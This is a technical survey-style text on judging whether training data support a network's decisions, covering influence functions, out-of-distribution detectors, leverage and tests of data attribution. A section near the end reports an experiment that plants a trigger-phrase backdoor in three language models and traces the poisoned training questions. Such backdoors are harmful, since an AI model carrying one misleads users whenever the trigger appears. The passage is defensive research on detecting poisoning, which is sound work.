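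The score can nevertheless be zero when evidence is scarce. If all twelve patients in a group recovered, every $r_i$ is zero and so is the spread, just as it would be for 12,000 patients who all recovered. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so this could affect most of their decisions. Although the spread grows as a group becomes smaller, it is also zero for an empty group if the model has a separate parameter for that group, because no draw contains a patient who would change the parameter. Schulam and Saria compare their score with the Laplace approximation, which drops the errors $r_i$ and uses $\nabla f(x)^\top\tilde H^{-1}\nabla f(x)$. That quantity is closely related to leverage and is largest in directions that the training data do not cover.

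*Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) deletes one training case at a time instead of resampling the whole training set. It uses influence functions, including a second-order correction, to estimate the weights $\hat\theta_{-i}$ that the model would have learned without case $i$. The residual $r_i = |y_i - f(x_i;\hat\theta_{-i})|$ is the error in predicting case $i$ from the other cases. For a query $x$, the method calculates $f(x;\hat\theta_{-i}) - r_i$ and $f(x;\hat\theta_{-i}) + r_i$ for every $i$. The uncertainty score is the width of the interval from a low quantile of the first set to a high quantile of the second.

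The residuals are the same for every query, so only the changes $f(x;\hat\theta) - f(x;\hat\theta_{-i})$ can make the width differ between queries. Deleting one case from a large data set usually changes a prediction very little. In the group of 100 patients, these changes are about 0.003 or 0.008, while the residuals are about 0.25 or 0.76. The interval therefore has nearly the same width for every query unless some training cases have unusually strong influence. For an empty group with its own parameter, deleting a case changes nothing, so this method, like the bootstrap, does not detect the lack of data. Its intended coverage, say 90 per cent, is also an average over new cases drawn at random like the training cases, so it is not guaranteed for a patient unlike any of them.

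### What each score requires

All these methods need the network's weights, but they differ in which cases and labels they use.

| Support score | Cases | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Size of influence functions or representer terms | Training cases | Training labels; the network's choice for the query |
| Size of TracIn scores | Training cases, saved checkpoints and learning rates | Training labels; the network's choice for the query |
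| Correlation with a trusted set | Trusted cases; no training cases | No true label for the query |
| Resampling uncertainty estimation | Training cases | Training labels |
| Discriminative jackknife | Training cases | Training labels |

For a network that uses the hospital's log to predict recovery, the two resampling methods can measure errors for drug B only on the younger patients who took it. If the network fits those patients well, the residuals will be small even if the drug works differently at 84.

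## How representation distances and confidence scores measure support

Confidence scores and representation distances need only one forward pass of the network on the patient's record, whereas influence methods need gradients, and most also need the training cases.

### Confidence scores

Logits are the scores $f_k(x)$, one for each action $k$, that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these probabilities:

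$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The auditor flags a decision when this value falls below a threshold, such as the level that 95 per cent of trusted cases exceed. She needs the trusted cases only to set the threshold. Li and colleagues note that this simple score still tends to perform as well as more elaborate ones on benchmarks.

The energy score uses the logits before normalisation. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) gives it as $E(x) = \log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, where higher values indicate a more familiar input. It is related to the maximum softmax probability (MSP) by $\log \mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k f_k(x) - E(x)$. The softmax probability depends only on the gaps between logits, while the energy score also depends on their overall level. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give a top probability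 of 0.88, as do logits of 10 and 8, but the energy scores are 2.1 and 10.1.

The energy score helps only if unfamiliar inputs produce lower logits overall. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because the loss depends only on the probabilities, and adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, an auditor who receives only probabilities cannot calculate the energy score.

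Several methods edit the activations before calculating a score. ReAct, for example, caps unusually large activations because unfamiliar inputs often trigger them and make the network overconfident. Guglielmo and Masana point out that such methods usually need a set of outliers for tuning, and that those that rescale activations can fail in networks that allow negative activations. Their alternative sorts the activations by size and replaces each with the average value at that rank among familiar inputs. The strongest features remain the strongest, and the method has no settings to tune.

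### Distances in the representation

The nearest-neighbour score is $r_k$, the distance used in the opening definition of support, measured between representations instead of raw inputs. A common version divides each representation by its length, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, and takes the $k$-th smallest value of $\lVert z - z_i\rVert$ over the training cases. If the auditor stores 512 numbers for each of the hospital's 20,000 patients, that makes about 10 million numbers, and a full search uses all of them for every query.

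The Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual cases with a summary. The auditor averages the representations of each class $c$ to get $\mu_c$, then estimates one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the deviations around these averages. The squared distance to the closest class is

$$d^2(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance scales each deviation by the usual spread in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.5. A case that deviates by 20 in the first and 2 in the second is 2 and 4 standard deviations from the average, so its distance is $\sqrt{4+16}$, or about 4.5. With 512 features, the auditor stores the class averages and a matrix of 262,144 numbers, however many patients the log contains.

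Estimating $\Sigma$ from few cases can make its inverse unstable. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) uses a standard correction called shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix. Müller and Hein, in *Mahalanobis++*, find that the lengths of representations vary strongly in some networks, which violates the assumption that each class follows a bell curve. They divide every representation by its length before fitting the averages and covariance.

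The Mahalanobis distance does not measure how much data there is. Copying every record in the log a hundred times would not change the averages or covariance, so the distance would stay the same. A class summary based on 12 patients can therefore give the same distance as one based on 12,000.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare inputs in several layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. They train one for each chosen layer, then average the features of the training cases in each class. A new input's score in a layer is the cosine between its features $z_l$ and the average $\mu_{\hat c,l}$ for the class that the network predicts, and the final score is the mean over layers:

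$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}.$$

A vision-language model labels each feature based on the 25 training images that activate it most. The labels can give an auditor some idea of why an input scored low.

| Score | What the auditor needs | Class labels | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Output probabilities | No | One run of the network |
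| Energy | Logits | No | One run of the network |
| Nearest neighbours | Representations of training or trusted cases | No | Storing and searching the cases |
| Mahalanobis | Representations of training or trusted cases | Yes | Estimating averages and a covariance |
| Sparse-feature cosine | Activations from several layers | Yes | Training an autoencoder for each layer |

### Confidence far from the training data

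Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier nearly certain of some class. The result holds when no two classes' logits respond identically to changes in the input.

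The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $t$, each unit switches on or off only finitely many times, so beyond some point every logit follows a straight line, $f_k(tx) = t v_k + b_k$. The logit with the largest slope $v_k$ then exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly with $t$. If two logits have slopes of 1 and 0.5 and both have $b_k = 0$, the top probability is 0.62 at $t=1$ and 0.99 at $t=10$. The energy score also rises without limit if the largest slope is positive, so both confidence scores would make the input look increasingly familiar.

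Distances can detect these inputs because the representation also follows a straight line, $\phi(tx) = tu + c$, and $u$ cannot be zero if the logits have different slopes. As $t$ grows, the representation therefore keeps moving away from the training cases. But dividing the representation by its length, which improves Mahalanobis distances, can hide an extreme input, because $\phi(tx)/\lVert\phi(tx)\rVert$ approaches the fixed direction $u/\lVert u\rVert$, which may be close to that of an ordinary patient.

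A hospital might receive such an input if someone enters a test result in the wrong unit, making it a thousand times too large. The theorem is less relevant to photographs, because pixel values have an upper limit, and to networks that normalise their activations between layers, because they are no longer piecewise linear. It also doesn't predict what happens at moderate distances, such as an age slightly above those in the log.

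### Strange inputs with familiar representations

A network can give an unfamiliar input the same representation as a familiar one. Suppose the only unit that takes a patient's age as input computes $\max(0, \text{age}-60)$. It returns zero for both a man of 40 and a child of six. If their other entries match, the two patients have identical representations, so any score calculated from $\phi(x)$ is the same for both. This includes confidence scores, because the logits are calculated from $\phi(x)$.

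Li and colleagues produced a similar overlap with photographs. They trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy, then showed it dogs. The task had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the representations of the two animals overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

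To estimate how much of the error comes from overlap, they trained a linear classifier on representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. An ordinary detector isn't trained on unfamiliar images, so they treat this classifier's performance as an upper limit on what a detector could achieve. On a difficult set of images from new classes, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, even with the largest network, which had learned from internet-scale data. Calling this error irreducible, as they do, is too strong, because a linear classifier cannot find every difference and the final representation isn't the only one available. Karmacharya and colleagues found that corrupted images separate more clearly from clean ones in some earlier layers.

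Even when the representations differ, a detector has to give the relevant differences enough weight. Li and colleagues reduced the representations to their main directions of variation and kept the number of directions that worked best for each set of unfamiliar images. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the directions that helped detect images from new classes made the detector worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar case will arrive cannot choose the best number of directions in advance.

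### Learning to detect without unfamiliar examples

No detector works against every kind of unfamiliar input. For any fixed score, someone could choose unfamiliar inputs that all score as very familiar, and the detector would miss them. A guarantee of detection therefore has to assume limits on which distributions the unfamiliar inputs can come from.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study such guarantees using probably approximately correct learning theory. Here, detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar cases, gets close to the lowest achievable error for every unfamiliar distribution under consideration. They prove that this is impossible in several situations, including some where familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap.

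An example shows why overlap matters. Suppose a tenth of familiar patients have test results in a region $R$, and half of all new patients come from an unfamiliar population. If all the unfamiliar patients fall in $R$, flagging everyone there as unfamiliar causes errors on 5 per cent of new patients, while flagging nobody causes errors on 50 per cent. If they all fall outside $R$, flagging $R$ only adds false alarms. The training data are the same in both situations, so an algorithm that uses only those data must treat $R$ the same way in both, and will be wrong in one.

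Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable and argue that some assumptions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. Which unfamiliar inputs a detector receives in use remains an empirical question.

### Whether the detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues conclude from these failures that a feature distance tests whether the network's features are unusual, and a confidence score tests whether the choice among known labels is uncertain, but neither tests whether the input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues argue that better formulas would not remove this mismatch, because training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes other inputs.

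Experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show the problem with confidence. Many of the pictures contain objects from several classes, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable even though the picture is familiar. Confidence scores separated these pictures from ones of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, as about familiar images.

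They also reject several remedies. Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain. Adding an "anything else" class works only when its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that later arrive. When they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, it recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

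They object that density estimates target the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})/p(x)$, which $p(x)$ alone does not determine. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true familiar density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Treating higher values as more unfamiliar gives 0.921, even though a density that produced this ranking would fit the familiar data very badly.

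An auditor checking support wants to know whether the training data contain enough comparable cases. Density and distance come closer to measuring this than the ratio does, as this example shows. An input at −3 almost certainly came from the familiar distribution, since the unfamiliar curve is centred on 2, but familiar inputs that low are rare, so the network has little evidence there. The objection about features still applies, because the network may have discarded whatever makes two cases incomparable.

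The position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* argues against the usual test, in which a detector must recognise inputs with a new meaning, such as letters given to a network trained on digits. As its title suggests, it proposes using detectors to check a network while it runs. In Guérin and colleagues' experiments, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images missed some of the classifier's errors, which supports part of this view.

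Balachandran, an independent researcher, complements Li and colleagues' critique with a test on scanned documents. A detector scored an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The benchmark labeled memos as unfamiliar even though the network had trained on them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the network without the memos, the same detector scored 0.911. Some apparent detector failures may therefore be errors in the benchmark.

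Much of the original problem remained in the corrected experiments. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained with examples of the unfamiliar class reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The representation contained the information needed to identify the unfamiliar class, but the detectors could not use it. Other representations may lack this information. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, even classifiers trained with unfamiliar examples had median performance close to chance.

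Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally improves detection, though not enough to solve the problem. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with newer networks and detectors.

### Bringing the action into the score

For the 84-year-old woman, $\phi(x)$ is the same vector whether the network recommends drug A or drug B. Her nearest-neighbour distance and her Mahalanobis distance to the closest class are therefore the same for both drugs, unlike her influence scores.

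The simplest fix is to count only the neighbours who received the recommended drug. Suppose her 50 nearest neighbours are all aged 82 to 86 and all received drug A. The count is then 50 for drug A and zero for drug B. Either recommendation would have passed a check based on nearest-neighbour distance alone.

Finding no drug B among 50 neighbours is weak evidence of a complete gap, as was finding none among the twelve patients over 95. With 50 neighbours, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To show that it is below 1 per cent, the auditor needs 299 neighbours without drug B. The hospital has enough patients over 80 for this, but for a smaller group she would have to include less and less comparable patients.

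Wider neighbourhoods can also hide a gap in the training data. Suppose the 50 nearest neighbours of a patient aged 81 include ten people aged 78 to 80, and three of those ten received drug B. The estimated rate is then 6 per cent, although nobody over 80 received the drug. The same error can occur for a patient aged 84 if the network's representation barely encodes age, because her nearest neighbours could then be 70. Counting by recorded age and diagnosis avoids that problem, but the auditor must decide which variables matter.

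Using a fixed number of neighbours is also misleading for the six-year-old. If 45 of the 50 nearest adults received drug A, the count makes drug A look well supported, however far away those adults are. Counting only cases within a chosen radius $\rho$ would give zero for both drugs, if the representation separates children from adults.

A gradual version gives nearer cases more weight. Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, replace a network's last layer with a vote among labelled cases, each weighted by $e^{-\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. They divide the weights by their total so that the votes form probabilities. This division removes the information about support, because the weights add up to one even when every case is far away. An auditor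 could leave it out and sum over the cases with the chosen action $a$:

$$K_a(x) = \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} e^{-\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert/\tau}.$$

Three patients with the same representation as hers add 3 to this soft count, while a hundred patients at a distance of $10\tau$ together add only 0.005.

The auditor can also measure distance between whole input-action pairs, for example with

$$d_i^2 = \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2 + w^2\,\mathrm{dist}(a,a_i)^2.$$

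This suits doses and steering angles, where a record of 10 milligrams is a reasonable precedent for 11. For separate drugs, the result depends on $w$. Suppose the representation is age in years, the distance between the two drugs is 1, and the oldest patient to receive drug B was 79. With $w=3$, the closest recorded pair to "84, drug B" is "84, drug A", at distance 3, although that record is no evidence of how drug B works. With a very large $w$, only records of drug B can be close, and the nearest is five years away.

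A third repair is to estimate the behaviour policy. The auditor trains a classifier to predict which drug the doctors gave and flags a recommendation when its estimated probability $\hat\pi_0(a\mid x)$ is below a cutoff such as 0.01. This requires the recorded choices but not their outcomes. If the hospital's own network predicts the doctors' choices, its softmax probabilities already estimate the policy. But this network gave drug B a probability of 0.7 at age 84, where none of the recorded patients received it. Because an estimated policy can extrapolate in this way and hide a gap in the data, the auditor should compare it with the counts.

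### Coefficients and leverage

A linear fit on the representation avoids choosing a neighbourhood, because it gives every training case a coefficient. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, use this to divide a decision among past cases. Put the training representations into the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, so that $G=\Phi^\top\Phi$ sums their outer products, and let the vector $r$ hold the outcomes of one action. Ridge regression chooses the weights $v$ that minimise

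$$\lVert\Phi v-r\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $(G+\lambda I)v=\Phi^\top r$. The prediction for a new input is therefore

$$\phi(x)^\top v=\phi(x)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\Phi^\top r=\sum_i\alpha_i(x)\,r_i,\qquad \alpha(x)=\Phi(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

Each case contributes its outcome multiplied by its coefficient. A coefficient can be negative, and a good outcome for that patient then lowers the prediction for another. Yan and colleagues therefore do not interpret negative coefficients as degrees of relevance.

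The outcomes $r$ do not appear in $\alpha(x)$, so the coefficients are the same for every action if every case has an outcome for every action, as in the data Yan and colleagues construct. The hospital's log has only one outcome per patient, so the auditor has to fit each drug separately, using only the patients who received it.

The decomposition is exact for the linear fit but not necessarily for the network. Yan and colleagues give a condition that guarantees the two choose the same action: no action's score differs by more than $\varepsilon$ between them, and the fit's first choice leads its second by more than $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.03$, the lead must exceed 0.06, so a lead of 0.10 is enough, but with a lead of 0.04 the network may have chosen differently.

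It might seem that large coefficients mean strong support, or that small ones do. Their squared length is

$$\lVert\alpha(x)\rVert^2=\phi(x)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}G(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

When $\lambda=0$ and $G$ is invertible, this simplifies to $\phi(x)^\top G^{-1}\phi(x)$, the leverage of $x$. Leverage measures how far a representation lies in directions that the training data cover thinly, so in this case longer coefficient vectors mean less support. The general formula for leverage is $\phi(x)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x)$, and for $\lambda>0$ the two quantities differ.

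Suppose $\phi(x)$ is a unit vector along an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $s$. The eigenvalue is the sum of the training cases' squared components in that direction, so 100 cases of length 1 pointing exactly that way give $s=100$. The squared coefficient length becomes $s/(s+\lambda)^2$ and the leverage becomes $1/(s+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the formulas give these values:

| Eigenvalue $s$ | Squared coefficient length | Leverage |
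|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

As coverage falls, leverage rises steadily, but the squared coefficient length rises to a peak at $s=\lambda$ and then drops to zero. Small coefficients can therefore mean either that many cases each contribute a little to the prediction or that none contributes. In the first row, 100 cases might each have a coefficient of about 0.01. In the third, a single case with a component of 0.1 would have a coefficient of 5, because the fit scales up its weak resemblance to the query. When $s=0$, no case resembles the query, and the ridge penalty sets the prediction to zero.

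If the recorded outcomes contain independent noise with variance 1, the squared coefficient length is the variance that this noise causes in the prediction. Without relevant cases, this variance is zero, but the prediction may still be badly wrong. Leverage equals the squared coefficient length plus $\lambda\,\phi(x)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-2}\phi(x)$. This added term is the expected squared error from shrinking the weights towards zero, if the true weights have independent components with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. It accounts for the entire leverage of 100 in the last row.

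The auditor can also detect the last row by using the coefficients to rebuild the query. Yan and colleagues show that the rebuilt query, $\Phi^\top\alpha(x)$, equals $\phi(x)-\lambda(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x)$. In these examples, the fraction of the query that is missing after rebuilding is $\lambda/(s+\lambda)$, which is 0.0001 for $s=100$, 0.5 for $s=0.01$ and 1 for $s=0$.

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, leverage depends on the amount of data. With $\lambda=0$ and representations that average zero, it equals $\phi(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x)/n$, where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance of all training representations together, so copying every record a hundred times divides the leverage by 100. Like the unnormalised distances, leverage also depends on the length of $\phi(x)$. Doubling $\phi(x)$ quadruples the leverage, and an input whose representation is zero has zero leverage, however unusual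 the input.

Ordinary leverage ignores the action, but we can correct this by using the separate fits for each drug. If $G_a$ sums the outer products only for patients who received drug $a$, the leverage for that drug is $\phi(x)^\top(G_a+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x)$. Suppose the representation has one entry per age group, equal to 1 for patients in that group and 0 otherwise. The 4,000 patients over 80 all received drug A, so with $\lambda=0.01$, a patient of 84 has a leverage of 0.00025 for drug A and 100 for drug B. Adding more young patients would not lower her leverage for drug B, which addresses Li and colleagues' worry that uncertainty can shrink for directions the data never cover. If the network instead gave her the same representation as a patient of 50, her leverage for drug B would be small because many younger patients received it.

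## Experiments that check whether the traced cases are the right ones

A trace might list 30 past patients as the basis for a recommendation, but an auditor cannot tell from their records whether the network relied on them. Researchers test traces by removing the traced cases and retraining the network, by planting cases whose effect they know in advance, or by generating the data from a rule that fixes how much each case should count.

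Retraining measures whether a decision depends on a case, not whether the data support the decision. Deleting one of 4,000 similar patients changes almost nothing, so the test detects little when a decision is well supported. The recommendation of drug B at age 84 would probably change if the auditor removed every younger patient who received the drug. The trace to those patients would then pass the test, even though the recommendation lacks support.

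An experimenter can plant cases by adding, say, 500 records with a deliberately wrong answer, then check whether the trace ranks them above the rest. This tests whether a method finds precedents that exist, but not what it does when there are none, because the planted records themselves support the behaviour.

A rule that generates the data gives a correct answer for every case and every decision, and the experimenter can create a known gap by leaving out all training examples from one region or for one action. But a network may reach the rule's answers in some other way, so a trace that disagrees with the rule can still describe the network correctly.

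### Retraining without the traced cases

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence functions with retraining on Iris, a small data set of flower measurements. Their networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. For the test flower with the highest loss, they took the top 16.6 per cent of training cases and compared their ranking by predicted effect with their ranking by actual effect after retraining. The rank correlation was 0.97 for a network with one hidden layer of five units trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 0.508 without weight decay. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also had lower correlations.

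Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with the standard approximation made only a small difference. Basu and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the curvature of the loss, which increased with network depth. Where the loss curves sharply, a linear prediction of how the weights will change can be very inaccurate.

On ImageNet, they found that the retraining results were noisy. The noise can easily be larger than the effect of one case. Suppose deleting a patient lowers a predicted recovery rate by 0.0025, as in the earlier group of 100, and predictions from repeated training on the same data have a standard deviation of 0.02. To measure the difference with a standard error of 0.001, the auditor would need 800 training runs with the patient and 800 without. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, that even approximate versions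 of this test take hundreds of runs, too many for large models.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the randomness of training as part of what a trace should predict. Training starts from random weights and takes the cases in random order, so one data set produces a distribution of possible networks, and each run draws one. The paper defines a case's influence as the difference between the distributions of an output with and without that case. This difference can be measured by the change in the mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

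Suppose every training run gives a patient a recovery chance close to 0.7. After the auditor removes one similar patient, half the runs give 0.5 and the other half 0.9. The mean is still 0.7, so the removed case has no influence on it, but the standard deviation has risen to 0.2 because that case had kept the runs in agreement. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such a case in a small regression problem, where removing one point shifted the average prediction most and removing a different point sharply increased the disagreement between runs. They also identified handwritten digits whose removal they predicted would change the variance much more than the mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

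To avoid retraining for every deletion, they follow the effect of a case through each step of the original run. If $r_t$ is the derivative of the weights at step $t$ with respect to the fraction of case $k$'s gradient that is left out, then

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,r_t + \eta_t\, g_t.$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the current batch's average loss. The vector $g_t$ is the case's gradient divided by the batch size if the case is in the batch, and zero otherwise. The first term carries the earlier effect forward, and the second adds to it whenever the case appears. Adding the final $r_T$ to the trained weights approximates the network that the same run would have produced without the case. Repeating this over several runs approximates the distribution of such networks. For a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the predicted distributions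 were closer to those from real retraining than the original network's distribution was.

Under certain assumptions, they prove that influence functions approximate the result of this calculation when training is long enough, even if the loss does not curve upwards everywhere. A single retraining run that contradicts an influence function is therefore weak evidence against it, and a fair test needs many runs. However, neither source of randomness can explain the results on Iris, because Basu and colleagues used all the training data at every step and started retraining from the already trained weights.

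A case's effect on the variance across runs is a better indicator of support than its effect on the mean, because runs tend to disagree where no data constrain them. But runs can also agree far from the data if the network's design makes them all extrapolate the same way.

### Different questions, different rankings

Two methods can rank training cases differently and both be accurate. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that influence depends on which output the auditor traces, what hypothetical change she makes to the training case, and how she assumes the weights respond. To separate the effects of these choices from approximation error, they trained a logistic regression model on 20,000 photographs of clothing. Such a model has a single best set of weights, so they could calculate nearly exact values for each definition of influence.

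They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column below converts $\tau$ into the share in the same order, which is $(1+\tau)/2$ if there are no ties.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the loss and on the margin | 0.747 | 87% |
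| Effect on the loss and on the logit | 0.408 | 70% |
| Removing a case and adding a tiny weight ($10^{-5}$) | 0.980 | 99% |
| Removing a case and adding a large weight ($10^{-1}$) | 0.771 | 89% |
| One gradient step and five | 0.957 | 98% |
| One gradient step and full re-optimisation | 0.043 | 52% |

The last row matters most to an auditor. A gradient product estimates the effect of one more training step on a case, while an influence function estimates the effect after training has converged again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, so the methods could trace the same recommendation to different patients and both be right.

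The result in the third row did not carry over to a small convolutional network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. For that network, the rankings from removing a case and from upweighting it were almost unrelated, with a $\tau$ of −0.052 or 0.060, depending on the weight. Part of this may be noise, because a network has no single best set of parameters to return to. Still, an auditor cannot assume that upweighting a case shows what would happen without it.

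### Recovering planted cases

Planted cases are rare by design, and researchers usually score methods for finding them by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are planted, and recall is the share of planted cases that the method flags. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of all cases that are planted, and a perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1.

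Li, Zhao and colleagues gave a fifth of 45,000 training photographs wrong labels, then ranked the photographs by how much they harmed predictions on a trusted set. Random ranking scored 0.198. TracIn scored 0.349 when it traced the loss on the trusted photographs and 0.602 when it traced the logit of the correct class. An approximate influence function did better with the loss (0.535) than with the logit (0.421). Representation similarity scored only 0.216, as expected, since it does not use the error a wrong label produces. Removing the top tenth of TracIn's logit ranking and retraining raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for its loss ranking.

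They then planted a conditional backdoor in three language models by fine-tuning each on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of these, a wrong answer appeared with the words "Review Set" and a trigger phrase. Another 500 were decoys, which had the same kind of trigger but the words "Practice Set" and the right answer. Each response gave an explanation and then an answer, so the trace could target the loss on the whole response or only the logit of the answer. The table gives the AUPRC for finding the 500 poisoned questions, with the standard deviation over three training runs. Random ranking scored 0.105.

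| Model | TracIn on the answer logit | TracIn on the response loss | Representation similarity | Success rate of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.872 ± 0.028 | 0.481 ± 0.223 | 0.492 ± 0.283 | 81% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.855 ± 0.059 | 0.246 ± 0.110 | 0.258 ± 0.235 | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 ± 0.029 | 0.115 ± 0.006 | 0.626 ± 0.243 | 49% |

The response loss averages over every word of the explanation, which the poisoning left unchanged, so the one wrong answer has less effect on it. An auditor should therefore trace the part of the output that contains the decision. Representation similarity had the highest average on Llama, but with three runs and a standard deviation of 0.243, its lead over TracIn is about one standard error. Llama also learned the backdoor less well, which may be why TracIn found fewer of the cases behind it.

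TracIn's advantage depended on saved checkpoints for Qwen and Gemma. A similar gradient score that used only the final network reached 0.221 on Qwen and 0.260 on Gemma, but it almost matched TracIn on Llama, with 0.448. Outside auditors who receive only the final network may therefore get much worse traces.

On Qwen, ranking by similarity also picked out decoys along with the poisoned questions. Its top 500 cases included 21 per cent of the decoys, compared with 10 per cent for a random selection and 0.1 per cent for TracIn on the answer logit. When the trace targeted the correct answer instead of the planted one, TracIn's score fell to 0.061, but the similarity score stayed at 0.492 because it does not depend on the answer.

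Retraining confirmed the logit trace on Qwen. The 500 cases that TracIn ranked highest included 84 per cent of the poisoned questions, and removing those 500 cases lowered the backdoor's success rate from 80.9 to 5.3 per cent. Removing every poisoned question instead lowered it to 5.0 per cent. The poisoned questions left among the other cases, about 80 on average, therefore had almost no effect on the model's answers. An auditor who only counted similar cases would have found about 80 precedents for a behaviour that the model no longer showed.

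Another experiment separates the two factors in the gradient product, the similarity of the representations and the agreement of the error terms. They planted 500 wrong answers among 5,000 science questions, this time without a trigger. Similarity alone scored 0.100 on Qwen. Including only the query's or only the training case's error term did not help, but multiplying by both raised the score to 0.984. The layer also mattered, since the same product scored only 0.320 with representations from the last layer.

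### When similarity finds the cases

Representation similarity did better than gradient methods in Jiao and colleagues' benchmark. In one task, each method must find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations, starting from other unsafe examples. On the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, similarity reached an AUPRC of 0.989, and the best gradient method, LESS, reached 0.627. Similarity also scored higher on a smaller Llama model, but LESS was slightly ahead on Pythia-1B, with 0.704 against 0.672.

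The scores fell once the ordinary conversations included safe refusals of similar requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, similarity dropped to 0.585 and LESS to 0.372, because both flagged many of the refusals. Scores for classifiers built to recognise unsafe text barely changed, with WildGuard going from 0.827 to 0.817. Much of similarity's success therefore came from finding text that looked like the reference examples. In a hospital, it could likewise match two records that share a diagnosis but differ in the one test result that should determine the treatment.

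Another task is to trace a fact in the model's output to the training texts that taught it. Because a method can find these texts just by matching words, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in them, for example changing Microsoft to Google, so that the model learned a false fact. With this change, gradient methods did better than similarity on the small models. On Pythia-1B, the top 50 texts ranked by LESS included 50 per cent of the correct ones, compared with 38 per cent for similarity. On Llama-3.1-8B, similarity and the cosine between gradients were nearly tied, at 62.5 and 62.6 per cent.

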